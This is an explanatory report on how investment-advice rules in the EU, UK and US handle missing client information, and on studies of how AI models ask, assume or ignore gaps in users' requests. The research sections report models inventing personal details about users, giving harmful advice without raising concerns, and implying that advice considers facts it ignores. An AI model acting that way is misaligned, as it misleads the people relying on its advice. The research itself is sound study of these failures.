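
The EU's main law on investment services, MiFID II, requires firms to collect all "necessary information" before giving investment advice. This covers the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including the ability to bear losses) and objectives (including risk tolerance). ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023) that firms cannot give advice without this information. The UK kept this prohibition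 after leaving the EU. Under its *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness*, a firm that does not obtain the required information "shall not recommend investment services or financial instruments to the client".

This looks stricter than FINRA's approach, but what counts as necessary depends on the advice. A firm should learn more about a client who wants advice on a whole portfolio than about one who wants to invest a small part of it. It should ask more before recommending a complex investment, and before recommending one that is hard to sell, it has to ask how long the client can leave the money untouched. ESMA also expects firms to collect more detail from inexperienced or potentially vulnerable clients. Kempermann and colleagues found that typical advice fits vulnerable people worst, so it makes sense to ask them more questions.

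ESMA gives unusually specific advice on how to word the questions firms ask clients. Its general principle is that firms shouldn't rely too much on clients' assessments of themselves.

| Instead of asking whether the client… | The firm should… |
|---|---|
| feels comfortable taking risk | ask how large a loss they would accept over a given period |
| believes they have enough money to invest | ask about income, loans and other debts |
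| feels experienced enough | ask which products they know, and how recently and often they have traded them |
| understands a product | set multiple-choice questions that have a right answer |

Even so, people's answers about risk can vary with how the firm asks.

ESMA also tells firms not to predict a client's experience from assumptions. A firm can fill in some answers from the client's past transactions, but only if the information is objective and reliable and the client can correct it. This would be a good rule for AI memory too. An assistant could show "credit card debt: $10,000, saved in March" and let the user change it before giving advice.

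ESMA's questionnaires should generally not let clients leave a question blank, especially about their finances. A skip button makes sense in a chat interface when the assistant can state an assumption or give a conditional answer instead, but a firm that can't legally advise without the information can't do either.

Clients sometimes contradict themselves, and ESMA says firms should contact them to resolve any contradiction that matters. Its examples include a client who knows little about investing but wants to take large risks, and one who is cautious but has ambitious goals. FINRA likewise expects firms to clarify what a customer wants when the customer's objectives appear inconsistent. An assistant that silently chose the more cautious answer, or averaged the two, would fall short of both standards.

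Firms also have to guard against clients or salespeople adjusting a profile until a risky product counts as suitable. ESMA suggests checking for profiles that changed in the days before a purchase.

European firms must also ask about one value judgment, namely whether the client has preferences about sustainability. They should ask this neutrally. If a client says yes but doesn't specify what they want, the firm can choose which aspects of sustainability to consider, as long as it explains this to the client and records that the client left the choice open. Here the regulator allows the firm to use a stated assumption about a value judgment, but only after asking.

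### Questionnaires from robo-advisers

Robo-advisers, which use algorithms to build and manage portfolios, often learn about a client only from an online form. SEC staff published guidance for them in February 2017. The guidance appears in *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), a collection of documents on digital advice from the law firm Morgan Lewis.

The staff found that some robo-advisers recommended a portfolio after asking only about age, income and financial goals. Others also asked about risk tolerance, time horizon or living expenses. Some forms gave clients no way to explain an answer, and there might be no person to ask follow-up questions or help a confused client.

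The guidance suggests that firms consider whether their questions gather enough information to support the advice, and whether clients can get an explanation or example when a question is unclear. It also suggests that when answers contradict each other, the form could alert the client and invite them to reconsider, or the system could flag the answers for someone to review. These are suggestions for meeting an existing duty, and the staff acknowledge that firms can meet it in other ways.

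A language model could fix several of these weaknesses. It can explain what "time horizon" means, and if a client who chose "20 years" has also mentioned buying a house next spring, it can ask about the discrepancy.

But conversation also makes another of the staff's concerns more serious. A robo-adviser should not imply that it considers information it doesn't use, or that its financial plan is comprehensive when it ignores the client's taxes or debts. Clients filling in a form can see roughly what the firm has asked, but in a chat they can mention a divorce, a sick parent and a car loan, and the assistant may reply sympathetically to all three without changing the portfolio it recommends.

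### Do the answers change the advice?

Human advisers can also collect answers and then make little use of them. *Retail Financial Advice*, a 2017 paper by Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, used data on Canadian households and their financial advisers. It compared how well a client's traits, such as risk tolerance and age, explained the share of the client's money in risky assets with how well the adviser's identity explained it.

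The traits explained only about an eighth of the variation between clients. Adding the adviser's identity more than doubled that share. An adviser's own portfolio also predicted the client's well, even after accounting for the client's traits. The average client paid more than 2.7% a year in fees for this advice.

An adviser can ask every required question and still recommend what they personally like. Suitability rules don't necessarily prevent this, because several different portfolios may be suitable for the same person. FINRA warns that documentation can't make an unsuitable recommendation acceptable. Even when a recommendation is suitable, a complete file doesn't show that the client's answers influenced it.

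AI models may have the same weakness on a larger scale. Human advisers have different habits, but a popular model can apply the same tendency to advice for millions of people. GPT-5.2, for example, might do this with its tendency to favor withdrawing 4% a year in retirement. But a model is much easier to test, because a developer can change one client trait at a time and see whether the recommendation changes.

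### How targeted support works

Full advice is expensive, and most people in the UK don't get it. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, reports in *Supporting consumers’ pensions and investment decisions* (2025) that only 9% of adults received regulated advice about investments, pensions or retirement planning in the year to May 2024. It estimates that advice and guidance currently underserve about 23 million people.

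The FCA's response is targeted support, in which a firm makes a suggestion designed for a group of similar people. Firms could apply for permission from 2 March 2026 and the regime began on 6 April, according to the FCA's web page on the policy, *PS25/22* (2025, later updated).

The main rules are in the Conduct of Business Sourcebook, or COBS. The FCA's *COBS 9B.4 Design of targeted support service* (2026) covers the design of the service, and the FCA's *COBS 9B.5 Delivery of targeted support* (2026) covers what happens with each customer. Suppose a bank wants to help people who keep a lot of money in cash. It would go through these steps:

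1. Identify a situation in which customers share a need. Here, they have much more cash than they need for emergencies, and it could earn more elsewhere.
2. Define a consumer segment, which is a group of people in that situation. If personal characteristics matter, the bank must list both including characteristics, which a customer must have, and excluding characteristics, which a customer must not have.
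3. Write a single ready-made suggestion for the segment, such as paying £200 a month into a diversified fund. The bank needs reasonable grounds to believe that this suits a person in the segment. The suggestion can mention more than one suitable product.
4. Check that a customer belongs in the segment, using information the bank already holds, new questions, or both. If the bank's information may be out of date, it has to check with the customer.
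5. Give the suggestion and tell the customer what it is based on.

For the cash savers, the bank might treat four details as follows.

| Detail | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Has £10,000 beyond an emergency fund | Including characteristic | Otherwise the customer may need the money at short notice |
| Can leave the money invested for at least five years | Including characteristic | Shares could fall just before the customer has to sell |
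| Owes money on a credit card | Excluding characteristic | Repaying the card would probably be better |
| Pays the basic rate of income tax | Assumption | The fund is in a tax-free account, so it also suits people who pay more |

A customer with card debt therefore can't receive this suggestion. The bank should consider creating another segment for these customers. If that isn't practical, it should, where appropriate, direct them to other help, such as MoneyHelper, the government-backed guidance service. A customer can fit only one segment in any one situation, so the same facts can't lead to competing suggestions.

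Firms can define some client segments without using personal characteristics. The FCA's example is a group of clients who hold a product when an equivalent one with lower fees is available. Suggesting the cheaper product makes sense whatever their age or income, so the firm has little reason to ask about either.

Other decisions depend too much on a person's circumstances for a suggestion designed for a group. A firm can suggest that someone consider an annuity, which turns savings into a regular income, and recommend features for it, but it can't recommend a particular annuity or give a quote. The FCA originally argued that group suggestions would be inappropriate for an irreversible lifetime product. A firm also can't suggest that someone combine several pensions, because that requires a more individual assessment.

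### What a firm may assume

The firm's segments must be detailed enough for it to judge whether the suggestion is suitable, but not so detailed that an investment adviser would associate them with a comprehensive review of someone's life. Assumptions help firms avoid too much detail because each one can replace a question.

Rule 9B.4.11R requires every assumption to be reasonable and supported by evidence about the kind of people in the segment. The FCA's *Targeted support* (2026), guidance for firms, adds that an assumption is likely to be reasonable if the market or consumers would generally agree with it, or if firms already use it when giving other investment advice.

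Under the guidance, even a reasonable assumption must also pass a test of materiality. The firm has to consider whether, if the assumption were wrong, there would be a "more than negligible risk" that the recommendation is unsuitable. If so, the firm can't rely on the assumption and must make the information one of the segment's characteristics.

Suppose the bank's records show that 97% of its cash savers have no card debt. Although it would be reasonable to assume that a typical customer has none, the bank has to check, because the suggestion to invest would probably be wrong for the other 3%. In a segment of 100,000 people, that is 3,000 customers. The bank doesn't have to check which rate of tax customers pay, because the suggestion suits them either way.

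Like a value-of-information calculation, this test considers whether a different answer would change the advice, but it ignores how likely that answer is. It therefore protects unusual customers more than a calculation based on average benefit would. An assistant could apply it to each of its unstated assumptions without estimating probabilities.

The test leaves less room for assumptions than the FCA first proposed. The FCA's consultation gave the example of assuming that customers are willing to take investment risk. The final policy allows this only when the assumption isn't material to suitability, which depends on the circumstances. A firm can instead ask customers to choose from a few levels of risk, or use a questionnaire that isn't too detailed.

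### Extra questions and volunteered facts

The FCA doesn't expect a firm to request more information than it needs to provide the service (guidance 9B.5.13G). The guidance doesn't ban further questions, but data protection law also requires firms to keep what they collect to a minimum. An assistant that asks for a complete financial history before every answer would go against both the guidance and data protection law.

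Rule 9B.5.11R still bars a firm from giving a suggestion when it is aware, or ought reasonably to be aware, of information indicating that the suggestion may not suit the customer. This covers relevant information that the team providing the service can readily access, but not necessarily something the customer told the mortgage department several years ago.

Customers may also volunteer facts they weren't asked for. If someone in the cash segment mentions that they expect to lose their job, the bank has to consider whether the suggestion could now be unsuitable, and it may need to ask another question. If the suggestion no longer fits, the bank can move the customer to a different segment or end the process. Alternatively, it can end the process as soon as a customer volunteers anything extra.

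The rules on volunteered information are awkward for a service that works through conversation. International Adviser's *UK wealth firms raise concerns over targeted support delivery* reports that the wealth manager St James's Place welcomed targeted support but warned that these rules "risk making delivery impossible in person". One proposed solution was to read the characteristics back to customers and ask them to confirm that they match. A chatbot would face the same difficulty, since people tell chatbots a great deal without being asked.

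### What the customer has to see

Under the FCA's *COBS 9B.6 Disclosure* (2026), a firm must tell the customer both the characteristics that include people in their segment and those that exclude people from it. It must also say that it designed the suggestion for that group, and whether it considered only its own products. Firms should also tell customers about assumptions "where appropriate", to help them understand the suggestion, but this is guidance rather than a rule.

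The difference makes sense if firms apply the materiality test properly. Any fact that could make the suggestion unsuitable should be a characteristic, so the customer will see it. The remaining assumptions shouldn't affect suitability, and listing them all could hide the important facts. The FCA doesn't want firms to give customers long disclaimers full of caveats.

The bank could write: "We suggest this for people who have at least £10,000 beyond their emergency savings, won't need it for five years and have no credit card debt." A customer who has card debt can see that the suggestion isn't for them, even if the bank's records are wrong. This is close to a conditional answer, but it only advises people who meet the conditions. A good assistant could also advise those who don't: "If you do have card debt, pay that off first."

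Firms must also test their disclosures and take reasonable steps to ensure customers understand them. AI assistants rarely have to meet such a standard when they state their assumptions.

### Rules for calculators

Regulators can also deal with missing information by allowing calculators. A firm can let people use a calculator to explore a decision, even if it doesn't know enough about them to give advice, as long as it shows how the calculator works.

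In the US, a broker can offer a model that suggests how to divide money between shares, bonds and cash without triggering FINRA's suitability rule, Rule 2111, as long as the model doesn't recommend a particular security. The model must also follow generally accepted investment theory and come with all the material facts and assumptions that could affect a reasonable investor's view of it.

A firm that offers a tool that simulates the likelihood of various investment outcomes must also comply with FINRA Rule 2214. The firm has to describe the tool's method, limitations and key assumptions, and explain that its results may vary with each use and over time. It must make clear that the projections are hypothetical and are not guarantees.

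Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, has similar rules for pension calculators and retirement estimates in its Regulatory Guide 276. Providers need to use reasonable assumptions and tell users what they are and why they are reasonable.

### Take-up and the dispute over targeted support

Targeted support has started slowly. Professional Adviser's *FCA reveals 13 firms applied for targeted support authorisation* (2026) reported in July that 13 firms had applied, up from seven in March. Professional Adviser's *Editor's view* (2026) said in August that provider take-up was starting to look "rosier".

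Large firms have adopted targeted support cautiously. Professional Adviser's *Aviva gets targeted support green light* (2026) reported that the insurer Aviva received approval in June and planned to launch in phases over the summer. Barclays received approval in September and promised a "carefully controlled rollout", according to Professional Adviser's *Barclays receives targeted support authorisation* (2026).

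The number of firms doesn't show how many customers have received a suggestion, or whether it helped them. The FCA estimates that firms could offer targeted support to at least 18 million people within a decade. Within two years of the March 2026 opening, it plans to review customer uptake and the kinds of products firms suggest. It may later examine whether customers are better off.

The argument for the regime is mainly about access. The FCA found that over half of people who had no adviser and held more than £10,000 entirely in cash had given little or no thought to investing. Forty-five percent of investors aged 18 to 34 had used social media for research. A suggestion from a regulated firm that has checked for card debt is probably safer than a stranger's tip.

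The argument against it is that customers get weaker protection than with full advice. The firm doesn't assess whether a suggestion suits each individual, so it can miss an unusual circumstance that it didn't include as a characteristic and has no reason to know about. It can also suggest its own products without considering others, provided it discloses this. The FCA dropped a proposal to require firms to make sure customers understand how the firm earns money from the service. Many customers may accept their bank's suggestion without comparing it with alternatives.

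Three respondents to the FCA's consultation warned that excluding characteristics could shut out vulnerable people. For example, the gig worker with card debt and no savings would not get an unsuitable suggestion to invest, but might get no suggestion at all. The FCA replied that firms should consider creating segments for excluded people or directing them elsewhere. It declined to make this compulsory, because it won't always be possible or appropriate, but it expects firms that do neither to have a clear reason.

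Firms worried instead about how narrowly to define segments. Julie Hammerton of the advice firm Hymans Robertson Personal Wealth told International Adviser that it could be hard to make them neither too individual nor too broad, and that the risk of having to pay compensation could discourage innovation. The FCA accepts that firms will interpret the limits differently. It has published practical examples and reports that the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints, will take them into account.

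Eight respondents also saw a tension between AI, which can tailor advice to one person, and a regime built on groups. The FCA replied that its rules focus on outcomes and should keep working as technology develops. This doesn't fully resolve the tension, because the upper limit on detail applies even if a model could collect and use far more information at almost no cost.

The benefits of targeted support probably outweigh the weaker protection for people who would otherwise leave their savings in cash for decades. This is much less clear for people who would have paid for individual advice, although the Canadian evidence suggests they may be giving up less tailoring than they think.

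The FCA is continuing to loosen its approach. On 1 December 2026, its *Simpler rules set to give firms freedom to help people make decisions* (2026) announced updated rules and guidance, which the FCA expects to give firms the confidence to offer more help to hundreds of thousands of people.

### How far the rules reach chatbots

As of late 2026, these suitability duties depend on who gives the advice and what it covers, not on the technology used. FINRA's rule binds its member firms and the people who work for them. ESMA's guidelines apply to investment firms and banks, even when an automated system gives all or part of the advice. A bank that uses a language model to recommend funds therefore has the same duty to know its customer as one that employs human advisers.

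FINRA doesn't let firms disclaim their responsibilities under the suitability rule, and ESMA takes the same view of statements meant to limit a firm's responsibility. A bank that adds "This is not financial advice" to a personal recommendation is still bound by its suitability duties.

A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot is usually not a brokerage or an investment firm, so these duties don't automatically apply to it. Much of what chatbots say about money would also fall outside the duties. Advice to pay off a credit card isn't an investment recommendation, and FINRA excludes general education about topics such as diversification and inflation from these duties, even when a broker provides it.

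The difficult case is a chatbot that hears about a user's circumstances and then recommends a particular fund. In the US, the Investment Advisers Act covers people in the business of giving advice about securities for compensation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that an investment newsletter's publisher fell outside the Act, largely because the newsletter gave every reader the same impersonal advice. A reply written for one user is harder to defend on that ground. In the UK and the EU, a business generally needs authorization to recommend a particular investment to a particular person. How these laws apply to a general-purpose chatbot remains unsettled.

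A user may therefore get very different protection from the same model. In a bank's app, it might have to ask about card debt before suggesting a fund for the $10,000, while on its developer's own website it might suggest one immediately.

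## What AI models do when information is missing

Where no rule requires an assistant to ask about card debt, the user depends on what the model does by default. To handle a missing parameter well, the model has to detect that it is missing, choose whether to assume, ask about or show it, and then use any information it gets. It can fail at any of these steps. Given the $10,000 question, a model may fail to identify that "debt" could mean a low-interest student loan. It may identify this possibility but recommend repayment without mentioning it. Or it may ask for the interest rate, get the answer "4%", and give the same advice it would have given at 20%. If errors at each step were independent, a model that got each step right 80% of the time would get all three right only about half the time.

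### Research agents that miss the gap

Deep research agents are AI systems that run many searches and write a long report with citations. If an agent misunderstands the request, the user may discover this only after reading the whole report. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests how three of these agents respond to underspecified requests.

In a study of what people leave out of their requests, three junior researchers used one of the agents, DR Tulu, for their own work over two weeks. Whenever an answer disappointed them, they rewrote the request and tried again. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version contained information that the first one lacked. Of these 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or population; 37% a precise technical term; and 33% a preference about the answer, such as which criteria to compare.

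Wen and colleagues then used a model to remove the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks. Each agent answered both the complete and the stripped questions, and an AI judge scored every answer against what the complete question had asked for. Removing all three kinds of detail lowered average scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Removing only the scope or the technical term often lowered scores too. Removing preferences usually did less harm, but these were mostly preferences about the report, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of omitting a preference such as risk tolerance.

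The share of cited documents that supported the agent's claims went from 71% to 69% for GPT-5.4 and from 50% to 51% for DR Tulu, and neither change was statistically clear. The third agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, doesn't cite its sources explicitly. A user who checks the references may therefore find nothing wrong with a report that answers a different question. In one case, the complete question asked about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention surgery, DR Tulu's report shifted toward patients who cough up blood from their lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

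Another model sorted the responses by whether the agent asked the user, stated an assumption and went ahead, or showed no awareness that anything was missing. Its labels closely matched the researchers' labels for a sample of 192 responses. The table gives the range across the three benchmarks for requests with all three kinds of detail removed.

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
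|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

The agents most often showed no awareness that information was missing, except on two sets of requests from one benchmark, where DR Tulu stated assumptions slightly more often. GPT-5.4 was the only agent that asked questions with any regularity, mainly when very little of the original question was left. When only the scope was missing, it asked less than 2% of the time.

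The agents seem to have filled the gaps from their training. When scope was missing, more of their search terms came from neither the request nor anything they had read. They also found more new documents but did not use them more in later searches. Wen and colleagues argue that an agent should distinguish what it can find by searching from what only the user can supply.

The experiment used only research questions. A model wrote the stripped versions, though a second model could tell them from people's real first attempts only 54% to 58% of the time. Nobody could answer the agents' questions, so the experiment can't show how much asking would have helped.

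### Why answers with stated assumptions scored worse

Wen and colleagues tested an agent under four conditions, with scope, terminology, preferences, or all three removed. In three of the four, quality fell more in runs where the agent stated an assumption than in runs where it showed no awareness that information was missing. This result appears to count against having assistants state their assumptions.

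This doesn't show that stating an assumption makes an answer worse, because the agents' own behavior determined which group each run fell into. They may have noticed a gap mainly when it was severe. Suppose half of all gaps are mild and lower the score by 10%, while the other half are severe and lower it by 40%, whatever the agent does. If the agent recognizes only the severe gaps and states an assumption each time, the scores for those answers will drop four times as much as the rest, even though stating the assumption had no effect. Wen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

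The paper's examples fit this. One question asked how a drug works in moderate-to-severe eczema. Removing the severity didn't lower the agent's perfect score, because it covered severe cases anyway. Another question named a species of fungus that traps worms, and the stripped version said only "a fungus". DR Tulu's report explained which kinds of fungi it covered, but its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. It was unlikely to guess the right species, whether or not it stated its assumption.

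The comparison also combines all three agents and benchmarks, and stated assumptions were much more common on one benchmark than on the other two. A fairer test would be to give agents the same requests and randomly assign whether they must state their assumptions.

Even that experiment would miss the main benefit of stating an assumption if it scored only the first answer. A user who reads "I'm assuming you mean bleeding from the lungs" can correct the mistake in a few words, but the judge's score doesn't count this. Still, the result suggests that when a gap is large enough for the agent to notice, asking may be better than guessing openly.

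### Recognizing ambiguity without asking

A model can also detect that information is missing without mentioning it. *Knowing but Not Showing* tested ten models on 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has a different answer for each film version. The models answered the questions in one test and judged whether each was ambiguous in another.

Nine of the ten models recognized between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous, but none asked for clarification on more than 5% of them when answering.

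The models may not know which questions are ambiguous, though, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% |
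| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% |

Qwen2.5-14B could hardly tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification more often than any other model, but it did so slightly more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones. Training a model to act on judgments like these would produce many pointless clarifying questions.

The models also identified different kinds of ambiguity than people did. They tended to attribute it to a name shared by several people or things, and they mentioned missing scope less often. Missing scope was the most common omission among the researchers who used DR Tulu, so models may be worst at noticing the information users most often omit.

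Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate but generally made them even less likely to ask for clarification. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking about ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. The study suggests that the models treat the passages as a sign that the question has an answer. This could be a problem for assistants that search the web before giving advice, because an article about student loans makes it easier to write a confident reply without revealing which kind of debt the user has.

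The models may have asked less often than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers told them to answer directly. A wrong guess about a trivia question also does little harm, so there was less reason to ask than in a conversation about someone's savings. An AI judge classified the replies, and developers have since replaced all these models.

### Advice that ignores the rest of a user's life

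The wording of a trivia question at least shows what is missing, but someone who writes "Should I take this job offer?" gives no hint that their partner has just lost a job or that their child is dreading another move. Litvak and Liu (2026) argue in *The Severance Problem* that models lack these facts and also fail to keep track of which kinds of fact they are missing. The name comes from a television series in which people at work have no memory of their lives outside work.

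One proposed remedy is a prompt that lists six parts of a person's life: body, timeline, stakes, history, roles and inner life. Each starts marked "unknown". The prompt tells the model to consider what it doesn't know, name it briefly and ask if it matters.

Litvak and Liu tested this prompt with ten invented people and 30 requests for advice, from what to have for dinner to whether to ignore a tax bill. For each request, they listed facts that would change what counts as safe advice. Five models answered with an ordinary prompt, the list of unknowns, a short memory of the user, or both the list and the memory. GPT-5.2, which could see the person's full profile, judged the replies. The table gives the range across the five models.

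| | Ordinary prompt | List of unknowns | Memory | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing details named per reply | 1.8–2.6 | 3.5–5.8 | 1.1–2.2 | 2.9–4.2 |
| Harmful advice | 5–19% | 1–10% | 2–13% | 1–9% |
| Helped with a plan without raising concerns | 7–20% | 2–9% | 1–7% | 0–4% |
| Invented or false personal details | 0–1% | 0–0.3% | 4–12% | 2–4% |
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.0–3.3 | 2.7–3.3 | 3.2–3.9 | 2.9–3.9 |

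The list of unknowns reduced harmful advice for every model. Litvak and Liu state that it did so by more than half, but for Qwen3 the rate fell only from 14.3% to 10.3%. Memory made advice more useful and usually safer than the ordinary prompt, but with it every model named fewer missing details and invented more. Giving a model a few facts about a user seems to make it behave as if it had the rest.

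It is less clear whether the six categories caused the improvement. The new prompt also included instructions to ask about what the model didn't know and to aim for the person's long-term wellbeing, which the ordinary prompt lacked. In a further test on Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers replaced the category names with meaningless labels such as "SLOT_1". The model still named 5.6 missing details per reply, compared with 5.8 for the full version and 2.6 for the ordinary prompt, so the instruction to ask may explain much of the increase. Harmful advice was rarer with the full version than with the meaningless labels (0.3% compared with 1.7%), but this is a difference of only about four replies, with 300 replies for each version.

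Two people checked some of the judge's ratings and agreed with 97% of them. They checked only how personal the replies were and how many unknowns the replies named, not whether the advice was harmful. Litvak and Liu also warn that a company could use the six categories as a checklist for collecting personal information and recommend getting the user's consent.

### Seeking context about health

People often leave out important details when they ask about their health. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) examined real conversations with AI models and found users who revealed their medical history only after receiving an answer. For example, a person might ask how to lower a lab result and mention later that their doctor had called it genetic and said nothing could be done.

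OpenAI introduced HealthBench, a test based on health conversations, in 2025. One of its seven themes is context-seeking, which covers whether a model detects that important clinical details are missing and asks for them (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Physicians wrote the scoring criteria, and an AI judge applies them to the model's next reply in each conversation.

OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, which tests models on the tasks clinicians use them for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September and corrected later that month, gives these scores out of 100.

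| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

These are overall scores, and the system card has no separate result for context-seeking, so a model could score higher without getting better at noticing what a patient left out. The largest gain is on the test for clinicians, who are more likely than patients to know which details matter. OpenAI recommends that test for measuring further progress because it believes the original HealthBench is close to the point where differences between the best models are mostly noise.

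Longer replies also have more chances to satisfy the criteria, so OpenAI subtracts points for length. GPT-6 Astra's replies on HealthBench Professional averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. Without this penalty, a model could gain points by covering every possibility when one short question would have served the user better.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Physicians compared replies from several models with replies that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. GPT-5.5 Instant less often failed to ask for needed context than either the older models or the physicians who wrote replies. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI was evaluating its own model and gave no figures for this failure. Physicians writing a single reply also can't interview the patient as they would in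 a clinic.

Prompting a model to ask more questions doesn't reliably help. Sayres and colleagues cite a study in which such a prompt unexpectedly lowered models' performance on health questions. They also warn that automated tests may overestimate how much models help people, which is consistent with Bean and colleagues' results.

### Using the answer

A model can also fail to use information it already has. In one of Litvak and Liu's examples, Claude Sonnet 4 had a memory of a 28-year-old woman with occasional chest tightness who wanted to train for a marathon. It recommended the training as a way to relieve stress and never mentioned the chest tightness. When the list of unknowns was added to the same memory, it raised the symptom before suggesting a plan.

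Litvak and Liu also measured how useful Claude Sonnet 4's advice was before and after they answered its questions from the invented person's profile. With only the list of unknowns, its usefulness score rose from 3.24 to 3.51 out of 5. With both the list and a memory, it rose from 3.57 to 3.67. Without the list, usefulness fell slightly after the answers, perhaps because the model had asked less relevant questions. But when the model had only a memory, which gave it a few facts from the start, its first reply scored 3.72, higher than any reply that followed questions. The scores don't account for the effort of answering.

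In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) gave four OpenAI models complete profiles of 1,000 artificial clients, so the models had no need to ask for more information. The clients differed in age, income, savings, debt, dependents, risk tolerance, time horizon and other details. The models divided each client's money among 20 products, such as savings accounts, bonds and share funds.

To find out which client details mattered, Ross and Lo trained a simpler statistical model to predict each allocation from the client's profile, then calculated how much each detail contributed to its predictions. The details were almost unrelated to one another, so the effect of age, for instance, couldn't be mistaken for an effect of income.

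| Model | Weight of risk tolerance for shares | Weight of risk tolerance for bonds | Most important detail for cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 74% | Risk tolerance (82%) |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 58% | Risk tolerance (37%) |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 39% | Risk tolerance (23%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 52% | Liquid assets (30%) |

Ross and Lo summarize this by squaring each detail's share of the weight and adding up the squares. The result is 1 if one detail has all the weight, and 1/k if k details have equal weight. For GPT-4o's allocation to stocks, it was 0.78, almost all of it from risk tolerance, which had 88% of the weight (0.88² ≈ 0.77). Income had very little weight in most of the models' decisions, and age and time horizon usually had far less than risk tolerance.

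No single portfolio is right for a given client, so Ross and Lo don't measure whether the advice was correct. They argue that suitability depends on both willingness and capacity to take risk. A 70-year-old who needs the money in three years may be as willing to take risk as a 30-year-old saving for retirement, but has far less time to recover from a loss. If the models respond mainly to willingness, these two clients will get similar portfolios.

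Advice should clearly give some weight to risk tolerance. Ross and Lo cite an earlier study of 32 models that found the same pattern and described it as broadly appropriate under standard portfolio theory. An average across 1,000 clients can also hide a detail that matters greatly to a few of them. But a weight of 88% is hard to defend because people report their risk tolerance unreliably.

Human advisers have a different weakness. In Foerster and colleagues' study, clients' traits explained little of the variation in portfolio risk. Clients' profiles explained 88% of the variation in GPT-4o's allocations to shares, so the model responded to its clients much more consistently, but mostly to one thing they had said.

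This weakness makes some questions useless. If an assistant asks about income, age, time horizon and risk tolerance, but only risk tolerance affects the portfolio, the user gives up time and privacy for nothing by answering the other three. Those questions may even do harm by making the advice seem more personal than it is. More disclosure can also be insufficient for other reasons, as Kempermann and colleagues found with highly vulnerable users.

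The newer models gave weight to a wider range of client characteristics, and OpenAI has released several more models since GPT-5.4, so the problem may be shrinking. Web search helped unevenly. When Ross and Lo required GPT-4o to search before answering, the weight of risk tolerance fell from 82% to 42% in its cash allocations, but only from 88% to 81% in its share allocations. With the three GPT-5.4 models, searching made different clients' portfolios more alike, perhaps because the models found the same current products for everyone.

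## How developers instruct and train models to choose

Developers can try to correct these habits by writing guidance on how a model should handle missing information and training the model to follow it. The written guidance covers both asking questions and showing assumptions, but published training methods mainly teach models to ask.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The default behaviors in the first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, included "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec* by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz. By 2025 the default had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to his *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under the new wording, a model can state its assumptions when a question isn't worth the interruption. "Appropriate" also permits more questions than "necessary", since a model can nearly always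 produce some answer without asking, so a question is rarely necessary.

This default was only a guideline, the weakest kind of instruction in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Context alone can override a guideline, so a user who writes "just give me a number" has probably overridden this one. The same version also covers actions that depend on what the user meant. An assistant that deletes every file when a user says "clean up my desktop" has misunderstood the task, and OpenAI wants models to look for such risks and ask as appropriate.

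On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version still lets models choose between asking and stating an assumption. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, the model should do one or the other when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action would be costly. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed.

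The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also allows something like a conditional answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the model should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous question if it can. He considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

The largest addition on this subject concerns memory and other context. KIberblick reports that models should separate what a user said from what the model inferred, and shouldn't treat a one-time request as a lasting preference. Users should also never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalization. Current models are probably far from meeting this standard, since Wang and colleagues found that giving models a user profile made the models leave out useful options.

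Mowshowitz also says that models should use context silently or naturally when possible. Silently using a user's home country is sensible, but doing the same with an old card balance is risky unless the model flags the balance as uncertain and checks it. OpenAI acknowledges that the models people use don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

### Anthropic's constitution and Forethought's draft

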